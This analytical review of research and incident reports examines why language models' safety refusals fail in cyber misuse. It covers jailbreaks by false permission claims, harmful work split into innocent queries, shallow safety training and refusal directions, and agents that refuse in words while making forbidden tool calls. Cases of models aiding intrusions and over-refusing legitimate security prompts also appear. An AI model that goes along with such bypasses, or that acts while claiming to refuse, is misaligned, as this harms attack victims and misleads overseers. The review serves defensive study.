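In *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), OpenAI reports no evidence that its models gave attackers new offensive capabilities. The report describes a group of accounts that appeared to belong to Russian-speaking criminals. The model refused their direct requests for malicious content, so they mostly asked for component code instead. In *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), OpenAI describes a model refusing to plan an influence operation, which apparently went ahead without its help. In such cases, the victim may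 still be harmed even though the refusal keeps the provider from taking part.

*Keep going bro, you've got this*, published in August 2026 by Cisco's threat research group, Talos, is a useful check on the providers because it draws on prompt logs that attackers left behind on computers. Talos concludes that, across models and platforms, guardrails gave little protection and a bare claim of permission was usually enough to get past them.

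The logs do contain refusals. Models often demanded proof of authorisation from apparent novices who said they were hunting for bugs. One model would not attack a live website with a known exploit unless the user produced written permission, but the same user got help with other attacks by claiming to own the site. Another model objected to an operator's tool for flooding websites with traffic, but only after writing the basic version. A Spanish-speaking attacker spent a long time trying to persuade a model, then switched to one without safeguards. The attacker's agent then copied a database with more than 1,300 users.

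A jailbreak alone does not make an attack succeed, and some attackers failed even though their agents cooperated fully. In one case in the Cisco Talos logs, an agent tried around 1.9 million passwords without a successful login. Talos also found that skilled users got far more out of the models than novices did.

Newer models may be harder to misuse. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable and Mythos models between December 2025 and August 2026, and says the models' safeguards greatly reduce their ability to do harmful cyber work. This evidence is encouraging but weak, because Fable 5 came out only in June, attackers could still use older Claude models, and Anthropic can count only the misuse it detects.

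### What incident reports leave out

A well-documented incident proves that something can happen and often shows who was hurt. The 14-company logs, for example, are enough to show that an amateur can use a commercial agent this way. But incident reports in general have the same selection problem as the 40-minute case, so they cannot show how often attempts succeed.

Known cases can greatly overstate how often attempts succeed. Let p be the share of attempts that succeed, s the chance that a success becomes public and f the chance that a failure does. Successes then make up ps / (ps + (1 − p)f) of the known cases. If 2% of attempts succeed, and 10% of successes but only 0.1% of failures become public, successes make up 67% of the known cases. If half of all attempts succeed, they make up 99%. A reader who sees mostly successes therefore cannot tell a fairly strong safeguard from a very weak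 one without knowing s and f, which nobody has measured. Anthropic warns that the cases it publishes "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel ones it has found.

The evidence is biased in more than one direction. Anthropic is more likely to notice a noisy campaign, such as the one with several operations per second, than a quiet one on a stolen account. Recovered logs come from people who made mistakes, so they overrepresent careless attackers. Experts are less likely to leave a CV among the evidence, which may partly explain why amateurs are so prominent in these cases. Forum researchers find sellers who advertise and miss those who deal privately. The true rate of successful misuse could therefore be lower than the headlines suggest, while the number of successful attackers could be higher.

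An incident report also cannot show what the attacker would have managed without AI. Anthropic assesses uplift by speed, scale and depth, but a real intrusion has no matching attack without AI to compare it with. The espionage group had money and trained staff, so it could probably have breached some of the same targets more slowly. The amateur probably could not have written the exploits alone.

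Judging a provider's safeguards, though, often means asking what the attacker could have done with another model. OALABS believes the amateur could have done the same with a less restrictive one. If so, a firmer refusal from Claude would have affected which model the amateur used more than what happened to the companies. If the other model had been too weak to find a way in, the refusal could have spared some of the 14 companies.

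## Why trained refusals fail: theory and laboratory findings

Claude told the intruder in Mexico that legitimate testers do not hide their actions, and minutes later it was helping to break into the tax authority. Rewording a request does not get past most security software. When a user asks for a protected file, for example, the operating system checks a stored permission. A language model has no developer-written rule to check before it replies. It computes a probability for every possible next token from all the text so far, adds one token to the text and repeats. A refusal is a reply that begins with words like "I can't help with that". In safety training, developers adjust the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine those probabilities, until such replies become likely after harmful requests.

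A model's tendency to refuse shifts with the surrounding text. In *Same Request, Different Boundary*, Yang, Hong and colleagues (2026) asked eight models 50 real but ambiguous cybersecurity questions in three ways: alone, after a history in which the assistant appeared to have refused, and after one in which it appeared to have agreed. The models complied 75.3% of the time when asked directly, 57.8% after refusals and 81.0% after agreement. A smaller repeat with several answers per question found a similar gap between the two histories, so the gap is probably not due to chance.

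### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

The best-known account of why trained refusals fail is *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), which proposes two causes. The first is competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to be safe. These aims usually agree, but an attacker can write a request that makes them conflict, and the model does not always put safety first. The conflict is present in the training formula itself. The formula for InstructGPT, a predecessor of GPT-4, which Wei and colleagues cite, rewards answers that people prefer, but it also penalises the model for drifting from its original version and for getting worse at predicting ordinary text. A change that makes the model refuse more can therefore increase these penalties, so training settles on a compromise.

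The second cause is mismatched generalisation. Safety training covers a much smaller range of text than the model first learned from. The model can therefore understand requests in forms that the safety examples never included, and its refusals may not carry over to those forms.

Wei and colleagues built attacks on both ideas and found that, for every request in a set drawn from the companies' own red-team tests, at least one attack worked on GPT-4 and at least one on Claude v1.3. Claude withstood one class of attack, which Anthropic had apparently trained it against, but not the others. Size did not help either, since GPT-4 could read some unusual inputs that the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo could not, and was less well protected when it did. Wei and colleagues concluded that safety mechanisms have to be as sophisticated as the model they protect.

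This evidence is indirect because the researchers could not inspect either company's training data or the models' internals. An attack designed around a hypothesis may succeed for some other reason. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still calls the two-cause account "a prominent hypothesis" and says researchers do not sufficiently understand why particular attacks work. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports new experimental support for mismatched generalisation.

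Some of the more persuasive support comes from legitimate requests that models refused. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,390 prompts from a competition in which students defend computer systems against professional attackers. All the prompts were legitimate, yet three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of them. The rate was 30.5% when a prompt contained terms such as "exploit" or "payload" and 11.2% when it did not. Such keywords explained only part of the pattern. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, a predictor of refusals that used a numerical summary of each prompt's meaning scored 0.83, while one that used only the presence of attack terms or a claim of permission scored 0.57. Campbell and colleagues infer that models refuse what resembles harmful content. A model like that will refuse harmless requests that resemble known harmful ones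 and miss harmful requests of an unfamiliar kind, which is roughly what mismatched generalisation predicts.

### Training that changes only the first few words

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, looked for the weakness in the reply itself. The probability that a model gives a reply y, made up of tokens y₁ to y_T, to a request x is a product:

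P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_{T−1})

The probability of a harmful reply is the probability that the model starts it times the probability that it then completes it, so training can suppress the reply by reducing only the first. Suppose the original model starts a certain harmful reply with probability 0.8 and, having started, completes it with probability 0.5, for a total of 0.4. If training cuts the first number to 0.001, the total falls to 0.0005 and the model looks safe. But the second number is still 0.5, so if anything makes the model start the reply, it will complete it half the time.

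To see whether real models follow this pattern, Qi and colleagues took the original and safety-trained versions of two small open models, Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, and fed both versions the same harmful answers to 330 requests. At each position k they measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far two probability distributions differ:

D_k = Σ_v P_trained(v | x, y_{<k}) × log [P_trained(v | x, y_{<k}) / P_original(v | x, y_{<k})]

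Here v runs over all possible next tokens, and y_{<k} is the answer up to that point. D_k is zero where the versions agree. D_k was high over the first few tokens and much lower afterwards. In a second test, the original Llama model continued from the opening words of a refusal. Its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to between 2% and 16%, depending on the words. The model could already finish a refusal before any safety training, so the training only had to teach it to start one.

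*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) explains why training takes this shortcut. In standard training, the correction to a token's score is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. A token with p = 0.01 therefore gets 99 times the correction of one with p = 0.99. Once a refusal has begun, the rest is fairly predictable, so the opening words receive most of the correction. The paper proves a version of this for the case where later tokens are almost certain. In the two Llama models it measured, later tokens were much more predictable than early ones but far from certain, so the proof describes real models only approximately. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) adds that early tokens influence every later prediction, so the parameters behind them receive corrections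 from many positions at once.

Different training can reduce this fault. Qi and colleagues trained the Llama chat model further on 256 examples in which a reply starts out harmful and then turns into a refusal. This cut the success rate of attacks on the opening of a reply from between 42% and 57% to between 3% and 5%, with little loss of general usefulness. On the same set of requests, the success rate of another class of attack only halved, from 37% to 18%. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that training in stages suppressed unsafe text between the 20th and 100th tokens 2.7 times as strongly as a standard method did.

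Depth may not be the whole problem, because Lyu and colleagues found that a model tends to continue whatever it has begun at any point in a reply, so it can abandon a refusal late as well as early. In their view, a model has to learn to recover wherever it goes wrong. *ShallowDefend* (2026) instead trains the model to write a short assessment of the request first, so the decision is no longer made in the opening words of a refusal.

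*ShallowDefend* also describes current models in general as shallow, but it cites Qi and colleagues, whose evidence is from 2024. Measuring depth requires a model's probabilities before and after safety training. Companies seldom release both for their commercial models, so outsiders can't tell how far the finding applies to today's Claude or GPT models.

### Refusal inside the model

A language model represents each token of text internally as a list of thousands of numbers. A direction is a fixed pattern across these numbers that grows stronger or weaker with some property of the text. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), by Arditi and colleagues, found that refusal in the chat models they studied depended on one such direction, and that strengthening it made the models refuse harmless requests. This suggests that a small part of the model controls refusal,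 while the knowledge needed to answer remains intact. Tampering with the direction requires access to the model's internals, which customers of a hosted service do not have.

Later work found that more than one direction can control refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, from safety refusals to a model's admission that it lacks an ability, and found a distinct direction for each. But strengthening any of them had much the same effect on behaviour, which suggests a shared core with variations in style. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarises two findings from 2025. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can each control refusal. Zhao and colleagues found that recognising harm and refusing are separate mechanisms, so a model can still register a request as harmful after a jailbreak has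 stopped it from refusing.

That last result fits Claude's behaviour in Mexico, where it named the warning signs and then went ahead, though nobody has published measurements of its internal state from those sessions. The result is also useful to defenders. *HARC* (2026) reports that, under some known jailbreaks, the signals for harm and refusal weaken while the model reads the request but return as it writes the answer. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) finds that the internal evidence of harm becomes clearer as a harmful reply gets longer. A monitor that reads the model's internal activity, such as the one OpenAI runs on Astra, may therefore catch a harmful answer after the model has failed to refuse the request.

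### Claims that a model cannot check

Training a model to recognize harm better does not help when the harm depends on who is asking. In the formula above, the probability of a reply depends only on the text x, so a hired tester and an intruder who send the same text are equally likely to be refused, however well the model is trained.

Intruders can claim to have permission too. Suppose that 10% of the people who ask for help with a penetration test are malicious, and that 90% of the malicious people claim permission but only 30% of the honest ones do. The malicious share of those who claim permission is then 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.27), or 25%, compared with 10% of everyone who asks. Under these invented but plausible numbers, the claim is a reason for more suspicion.

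Some models do seem to react this way. Campbell and colleagues found that models refused 21.8% of prompts that included a statement of authorisation and 11.6% of those that didn't. Removing the statement from the same prompts lowered the rate to 13.7%, so the statement itself accounted for much of the difference. Yet a claim of permission helped the attacker in most of the incidents described earlier, so models have learned conflicting responses to a statement that carries very little information.

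*A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* (Jones, Dziemian et al., 2026) tested eight models as agents on tasks involving sites in government, healthcare, power and transport. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused every task when the target was a crude mock-up with a real site's address, but none when the target was a realistic page set into a real website. Six of the eight models refused at most 5% of the realistic tasks. Agents inspected the target, recognised a live system and refused in only 18 of 800 runs. Jones and colleagues conclude that refusals depend more on how the user describes the target than on the target itself. They propose that agents examine the target before deciding and always refuse offensive work in those four sectors. This rule would have covered the Mexican tax authority, but it would also block legitimate work by testers hired by hospitals.

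Checking the target does not establish who the user is. Abbas and Xu (2026), in *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer*, told five models that the user was one of their developers, and all five rejected the bare claim. When the user asked them to verify it, Claude declined to set a test, and ChatGPT set one but said that knowledge does not prove identity. Qwen, Mistral and Llama each eventually accepted the claim based on a test they had written and marked themselves. Qwen and Mistral then said that developer status gave the user no extra access. Those are only the models' own statements, but Llama also kept refusing specific requests for secrets. Abbas and Xu recommend that proof of identity always come from outside the conversation. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise suggests tiers of access that depend on how thoroughly a provider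 has verified the user.

### Harm spread over ordinary steps

A harmful project can also consist of steps that are each harmless alone. *LLM Censorship* (2023) argues that a filter that judges outputs one at a time cannot stop someone from combining permitted outputs into a forbidden whole. In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) mention fraudsters who applied for jobs under false identities and asked models for cover letters and interview answers, as honest applicants do.

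Brown and colleagues measured how much splitting up a harmful request helps an attacker, using 50 dangerous biology questions that safety-trained models normally refuse. GPT-5 answered 1.3% of them correctly when asked directly, at most 19% under the conventional jailbreaks they tried, and about half when the work was split into separate, innocent-looking queries. The questions were multiple choice, so some correct answers may be guesses, and answering correctly is far from producing a usable weapon. Even so, the split queries got substantial help from a model that had become very hard to jailbreak openly.

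*A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (2026) found that models gave more actionable help when a task's steps sounded benign than when they sounded malicious. For Claude Sonnet 4, the average rating rose from 1.25 to 2.03.

Yang and colleagues found the opposite when all the steps were visible in one conversation. Compliance fell from 74.2% for direct requests to 57.2% after a dialogue that worked through the task in stages. Six of the eight models became more cautious, while the other two, both from OpenAI, became less so. Of the answers that changed from compliance to refusal, 54% referred to the earlier dialogue, compared with 5% of those that stayed compliant. So most of these models could use the history when they had it. In Brown and colleagues' test, each query arrived without the others, so no amount of training could have let the model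 take them into account. A provider that keeps records for each account can link the queries, at least until the user changes accounts.

### Whether better training will be enough

Researchers disagree about whether these faults are built into language models or can be fixed by better training. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Wies and colleagues, 2023) argues mathematically that they are built in, because if training weakens an unwanted behaviour without removing it, some prompt will bring it back. The argument treats the model as a mixture of a well-behaved part and a badly behaved part with a small weight α. Text that is more typical of the bad part raises that part's weight, just as evidence raises the probability of a hypothesis. If α is one in a million and each piece of text doubles the odds of the bad part, 20 pieces make the two parts about equally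 likely. Training that makes α a thousand times smaller raises the number of pieces needed to only about 30.

The theorem concerns whether such a prompt exists, not how long someone would need to find it or whether the provider would notice first. Refusals that take a long time to override are still useful. Wei and colleagues' claim that scale alone will not solve the problem is also compatible with this, since developers can change how they train models as well as how much.

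The best evidence for improvement comes from comparing successive models. In Brown and colleagues' tests, the conventional jailbreaks got correct answers from Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 53% to 67% of the questions, but from GPT-5 on at most 19%. The models come from different companies, and filters around GPT-5 may account for some of the gap. OpenAI's comparison of Astra with its predecessor, described earlier, tested two models from the same company without filters and also found a large rise in refusals.

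*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) tested whether reasoning before answering improves models' decisions about safety, as many developers hope. With reasoning turned on, none of the four open models tested, which had up to about 20 billion parameters, got better at both refusing harmful requests and accepting harmless ones. Reasoning changed the usual answer to at most 30% of prompts. A simple predictor could usually determine whether a model would refuse from its internal state at the first token of the reasoning, scoring 0.84 to 0.95 on the same scale as before. The outcome rarely changed after the first fifth of the reasoning.

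Most of the existing defences tested reduced compliance with harmful requests but also increased refusals of harmless ones. One training method cut Qwen3-8B's compliance with harmful requests from 87% to 31%, but raised its refusals of harmless ones from 6% to 45%. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), published five months later, reports a training method that changes a model's reasoning and answers throughout on harmful requests but hardly at all on general ones. This is promising, though harmless requests that look dangerous are a harder test than general ones.

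*Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) found that in several reasoning models, the internal signal for refusal stayed strong through most of the reasoning and dropped just before the answer. The study traced the drop to a small set of components, which may make it easier to repair than a general failure to deliberate. Ri and colleagues' results suggest that this is not the only fault, and neither study covers the largest commercial models.

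Some of these faults are probably easier to fix than others. New methods have already overcome shallow training in small models. Better training will probably reduce competing objectives and mismatched generalisation but not eliminate them, because developers want models to be helpful and cannot foresee every form a request may take. To recognise false claims of authority or work split across separate conversations, the model needs information that only the provider or deployer can supply.

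## The same request in chat and with tools: controlled comparisons

Most of the laboratory tests described so far scored a model's written answer to a request. Intruders who use a coding agent want it to run commands, and a model that refuses to describe an attack might still carry one out. Researchers check for this by giving a model the same harmful request twice, once in plain chat and once with tools, and counting the refusals.

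A comparison between chat and tool use has to use the same requests because refusal rates vary a great deal between test sets. As an agent, Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 85.2% of the harmful tasks in *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) but only 57.6% of those in *SafeArena* (2025), a test for agents that use websites. The model had tools in both tests, so having tools cannot explain the difference.

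Wording can matter just as much. *Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests* (2026) tested eight models without tools. Refusals rose from 52% to 88% when the researchers reworded requests to do something as questions about whether doing it was acceptable. People often ask chatbots questions and give agents instructions, so a comparison that doesn't keep the wording the same could find a large gap that tools didn't cause.

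### Tests from 2024 and 2025

AgentHarm contains 110 openly malicious tasks, or 440 with variations, in 11 categories such as fraud and harassment. The agent uses imitation tools that return prepared results. Without a jailbreak, GPT-4o mini refused 22% of the tasks and Mistral Large 2 refused 1.1%. In a side comparison, models refused chat-only versions of the tasks more often than agent versions.

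In the same year, Kumar and colleagues tested GPT-4o as a browser agent. According to *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026), the agent pursued 98 of 100 harmful goals, although the model refused the same requests in chat. However, people had rewritten the prompts for the agent, so the two tests differed in their prompts as well as in browser access.

In *Breaking the Code* (October 2025), Saha, Chen and colleagues tested coding agents with a test set called JAWS-Bench. They ran seven models inside OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, and asked for malicious programs. When the agents had only a written prompt and an empty folder, they complied with 61% of requests on average, and 27% of requests produced a harmful program that ran without errors. When the folder held one unfinished malicious file, about 71% of attempts produced harmful code. When it held a project of several files,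 about 75% did.

GPT-4.1 showed the change most clearly. It complied with 33% of requests in the empty folder and 97% to 98% when code was already there. Saha and colleagues think existing code makes a harmful request look like routine completion. That is plausible, but the tasks also differed between the settings, so the rise does not measure the effect of the code alone.

Saha and colleagues made a closer comparison by running the same models on the same openly harmful requests with and without the agent. They report that the agent raised attack success 1.6-fold, which is the average of seven ratios, one per model. The average success rate rose from 31% to 45%, or 1.4-fold. For GPT-4.1, the rate fell from 34% to 15% because the model often asked a clarifying question that nobody was there to answer, and so produced no code. It did not refuse more often, and still agreed to help in about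 35% of cases.

In these runs, agents often refused at first and complied some steps later. An agent that keeps working has to refuse at every step, rather than just once as in chat. If a model refused with 95% probability at each of ten independent steps, it would refuse throughout the run only about 60% of the time. Real steps are not independent, so the actual drop in refusals could be much smaller.

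Evidence on coding agents is still scarce. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026) reviewed 13 sets of malicious-code prompts and found that only JAWS-Bench combined an agent with jailbreak prompts. A July 2026 study tested four models from Anthropic and Google in GitHub Copilot, a commercial coding assistant. The models produced harmful output for about 1% of 204 requests, both in direct chat and in a single coding step, but for all 204 under a multi-step jailbreak.

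### Refusing in words while acting

In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira compared a model's final message with the tool calls it had made in the same run, looking for runs in which the model refused in words but had attempted a forbidden call. The models had tools in every run, although later papers cite the study as a comparison of chat with tools. Cartagena and Teixeira tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, in six fields such as finance and pharmaceuticals, and collected 17,420 usable runs.

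Runs that combined a written refusal with a forbidden call were common for some models. When the standing instructions encouraged tool use, 211 of GPT-5.2's 266 written refusals (79%) came with a forbidden call, compared with 7% for Claude. When the instructions stressed safety instead, 219 such runs remained across the six models, or about 5% of the harmful requests in that condition. Some of these models may have looked at the data first and then decided not to help. An agent that refuses after exporting patient records has already done the harm, whereas a late refusal in chat still withholds the answer.

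Claude's results also show that a model can score well without judging its actions better. With neutral instructions, Claude avoided forbidden calls in 80% of runs, compared with 21% to 33% for the other five models. But it made no tool calls at all in 74% of runs. In the 26% of runs where it did use a tool, it avoided forbidden calls only about 23% of the time. The six models ranged from 11% to 24% on this measure. Claude's advantage therefore came mostly from not using tools at all. This does benefit potential victims, but it offers little protection once an attacker has persuaded the agent to start.

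In 222 of its 254 unsafe runs, Claude identified the attack in its reasoning before going ahead. The count comes from a rough keyword search, but the pattern resembles Claude's first session in Mexico. In a separate run, Claude recognised the attack but relied on access controls to check whether the user had permission. A safeguard outside the model then blocked the calls.

In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) ran the same prompts with and without tools on Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B. The models handled payments for a simulated bank that allowed at most $1,000 per transfer. With tools, Llama attempted or made forbidden transfers in up to 85% of runs, depending on the type of request, but in chat it never gave advice that broke the rule.

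This contrast is weaker than it looks. A model without tools cannot make a transfer, so it cannot commit the violation the test counts. The requests were also ordinary errands, so the experiment shows how well two models follow a company rule, not how well they refuse to help an attacker.

### Requests refused in chat, then repeated with tools

In *Behavior Beyond Text* (October 2026), Gupta, Saha and colleagues added the chat condition that *Mind the GAP* lacked. They wrote 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law, half of them harmful. Each request came in three versions: one for plain chat, one for a model with tools, and one with tools and added pressure to comply. They tested five open models with between 7 and 70 billion parameters.

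Claude Opus 5 judged whether the chat answers were refusals. For the versions with tools, 20 fixed rules checked each call for forbidden actions, such as requesting protected health data or leaving out a required approval. The rules wrongly flagged 1.4% to 3.4% of harmless runs. The main measure is the share of harmful requests a model refused in chat that led to a forbidden call when it had tools. This ranged from 10% for Command R 7B to 52% for Qwen3-14B.

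Gupta and colleagues conclude that refusal in chat is a poor guide to how safely a model acts. Their own table allows a further check, because it also covers the requests that a model did not refuse in chat. Each model received 384 harmful requests in all three versions:

- Qwen3-14B refused 75.3% of them in chat, or 289. With tools, 51.9% of those 289 led to a forbidden call, or 150.
- It made forbidden calls on 54.4% of all 384 requests, or 209. The other 59 therefore came from the 95 requests that it had not refused in chat, a rate of 62%.

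For Qwen, a refusal in chat lowered the chance of a forbidden call only from 62% to 52%. For Llama-3.1-70B, it lowered the chance from 48% to 23%, and the other three models also made fewer forbidden calls on requests they had refused in chat. Chat refusals therefore partly predict how a model will handle the same request with tools. They are much less useful for comparing models, since Qwen and Llama refused almost the same share of requests in chat but differed by a factor of more than two with tools.

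Low scores can also mislead. Command R appears safe partly because it seldom uses tools. It used a tool on only 11% of harmful requests, and it broke a rule every time it did. It also used tools on just 40% of harmless requests, compared with 83% for Llama.

Most of the gap between chat and tool use was present without the added pressure. The pressure raised the main measure from 52% to 66% for Qwen and from 29% to 35% for Mistral 7B, but did not raise it for the other three models.

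The chat prompts did not mention tools, while the others named specific ones, so the wording changed along with the tools. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot attribute the failures to the tools. *Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests* found a 36-point change from wording alone, so wording could account for a large part of the effect.

In another matched test, *Tool-Framing Bypasses LLM Safety* found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 80.7% of direct requests and 69.9% of the tool versions. The refusal rates of two other models fell further, by 31 and 40 points.

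### Adding the tools in steps

*Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues, 2026) came closer to isolating the effect of tools. The researchers kept the text of AgentHarm's requests unchanged and varied the instructions and tools around it. In the first condition, the model was an ordinary chatbot. In the second, its standing instructions described it as an autonomous agent, but it had no tools. In the third, it could see the tools but had to answer in prose. In the fourth, it was told to carry out the request. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that each of the eight open models refused.

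| Model | Plain chat | Agent role, no tools | Tools visible, prose answer requested | Action requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 97.1 | 99.0 | 74.4 | 53.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.8 | 96.9 | 73.0 | 29.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1 | 96.3 | 39.5 | 9.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89.2 | 97.4 | 64.2 | 60.7 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 72.5 | 80.6 | 53.5 | 45.4 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 93.5 | 94.0 | 85.0 | 78.0 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5 | 92.1 | 79.1 | 67.3 |
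| gpt-oss-20b | 99.8 | 98.1 | 82.6 | 79.4 |

When models were told that they were agents, their refusal rates changed by between −2.4 and +8.2 points, and the two largest changes were increases. This is evidence against the idea that models refuse less simply because they are told they are agents.

The tools themselves had a much larger effect. Qwen3-32B's refusals fell by 23.9 points when the tools became visible and by another 43.5 when the researchers asked the model to act, so just over a third of the total fall came before any request for action. Part of that third may be due to the standing instructions, which told the model to use tools whenever it could. When Rodríguez and colleagues removed that instruction, visible tools lowered refusals by 15.7 points compared with plain chat. The fall was smaller for every model but did not disappear for any.

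These figures are less certain because the scoring method changed when the tools were introduced. A judge model scored the answers in the first two conditions, while a program searched the output in the last two for calls to the relevant tool. If a model helped in prose or garbled its call, the program could count this as a refusal, which would make the fall in refusals look smaller than it was.

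The chat figures may err in the opposite direction. AgentHarm's tasks call for actions, such as sending an email, that a chat model cannot perform. Rodríguez and colleagues did not count an answer as a refusal if it mentioned only the missing tools, but they did count refusals that gave no reason, which made up 43% of Qwen3-32B's answers in chat. By the same definition, the models refused 23% to 61% of the harmless versions of the tasks in chat. Some of the refusals that disappeared when the models were given tools may therefore have had little to do with harm.

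Counting only chat refusals that mention harm affects the models differently. Qwen3-32B's chat refusal rate drops to 54%, still well above its 30% with tools, while Llama-3.1-70B's drops to 18%, far below its 61% with tools. Because the tool figures have no equally strict version, this does not show that tools made Llama safer, only that the size, and perhaps the direction, of the change in its refusal rate between chat and tools depends on what counts as a refusal.

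### Context dilution and displaced attention

*MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2026) avoided the mismatch in scoring. It studied multimodal models, which take images as well as text. A typical request included a photograph of a pickpocket and asked how to do the same. The tools only helped the model examine the picture, for example by zooming in or reading text. Both conditions therefore ended in a written answer that the same judge, GPT-5.2, could score. People agreed with its verdict on 97 of 100 sampled answers.

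All 11 models refused less often with tools than in chat. On average, they failed to refuse 38.0% of harmful requests with tools, up from 32.3% in chat. The rate rose from 20.8% to 25.5% for Claude Opus 4.7, from 14.6% to 16.8% for GPT-5.4, and from 38.7% to 51.3% for GLM-5V-Turbo, the largest increase. Takehi and colleagues also tested the five commercial models with shorter instructions. Tools raised their failure rate by 3.8 percentage points with the shorter instructions and 4.2 with the original ones, so the instructions account for little of the effect.

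These increases are much smaller than most of those in the other autumn studies. The better matching may be one reason. Another may be that the tools could not do anything harmful, so the experiment does not test what happens when a model has the means to act. It may also understate the effect in finished products. Google's version of Gemini 3 Flash with built-in image tools failed to refuse 48.2% of requests, compared with 33.1% for the ordinary version, although the researchers could not control how it used its tools.

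Takehi and colleagues propose two explanations. The first, which they call context dilution, is that as tool results pile up in the prompt, the original request makes up less of it and its harmful purpose carries less weight. They found that, on requests a model had refused without tools, failures were close to zero when the model had tools but made no calls, and rose steadily with one, two, and three or more calls.

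This pattern would also appear if tool results had no effect on refusal. A model that is going to refuse can do so without examining the picture further, so refusals will tend to come after few calls. The researchers got better evidence by repeating the original request just before the final answer, which reduced failures in every model. When they replaced the zoom tool with a fake that returned the same picture, failures stayed at about 34%, so the content of the tool's results hardly mattered. This fits dilution, since even a useless result makes the prompt longer, but it also fits any explanation in which calling a tool itself weakens refusal.

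The second explanation is that describing the tool results draws the model's attention away from safety. To test this, Takehi and colleagues compared how models began their answers in cases where they refused both with and without tools. The share of refusals that opened with a description of the image rose from about 19% without tools to 52% with them. Opening this way could weaken refusal because, at least in the small models that Qi and colleagues studied, safety training acts mainly on the first few words of a reply. But the comparison included only refusals, so it doesn't show that this change makes models fail to refuse.

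Dilution cannot explain all of the gap. In the main experiment by Rodríguez and colleagues, refusals fell within a single exchange, before any tool had returned a result. When they let the models work through the tasks over many turns, refusal rates differed from the single-exchange figures by about 6 points on average, rising for four models and falling for the other four. If long runs steadily wore down refusal, the rates should have fallen for most models.

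### Signals inside the model

Rodríguez and colleagues inspected the open models and did not find that tools stop a model from recognising harm. A measure of harmfulness derived from a model's internal activity in chat could still separate harmful from harmless requests with tools, scoring between 0.76 and 0.91, where 0.5 is chance. Tools instead changed how strong this signal had to be before the model refused. The difference was greatest for the requests that scored as least harmful, where refusal rates in chat and with tools differed by 43 to 98 points. Many security requests are ambiguous in this way, so agents may lose most of their caution where intent is already hardest to judge.

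The refusals that remained when models had tools were also easier to override. Rodríguez and colleagues ran the same automated attack on requests that a model had refused in both settings. In all seven models they tested this way, the attack overrode more refusals with tools than in chat. But they used only 8 to 12 requests per model, and the gap ranged from 8 to 100 percentage points.

Gupta and colleagues examined the internal direction that Arditi and colleagues had linked to refusal. Its signal was weaker with tools than in chat in four of the five models, and in all five a weaker signal predicted forbidden calls fairly well. The original finding, that removing this direction makes a model refuse less, held up only in part. Refusals fell in three models, though only slightly in Llama, and rose in Qwen and Gemma.

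Restoring the refusal signal to its level in chat prevented between 13% and 34% of forbidden calls in four models and 90% in Gemma. In most of these cases, the model made no call rather than a safer one. A weakened refusal signal is therefore at best part of the explanation. The evidence from inside the models also comes only from open models smaller than the leading commercial ones.

### Unable or unwilling

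Weak models can also distort the results because they agree to harmful tasks and then fail at them. In the multi-turn test by Rodríguez and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B refused 32% of requests, but when it called a harmful tool, it met every requirement of the task only 6% of the time. In JAWS-Bench, Llama-3.1-70B agreed to 85% of requests in the folders with several files but produced harmful code for only 45%. A study that counts completed harm will rate such models as safer than a study that counts refusals would. A more capable successor that refused equally often would do more damage.

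Capability and size do not predict how many refusals a model loses, though. With tools, the larger Llama lost far fewer refusals than the smaller one, but the larger Qwen lost more than the smaller one. In the multimodal study, failures rose by an average of 4.2 points in the commercial models and 7.0 in the open ones. None of these comparisons included Fable 5 or Astra, and developers can train their agents against the problem once they know about it.

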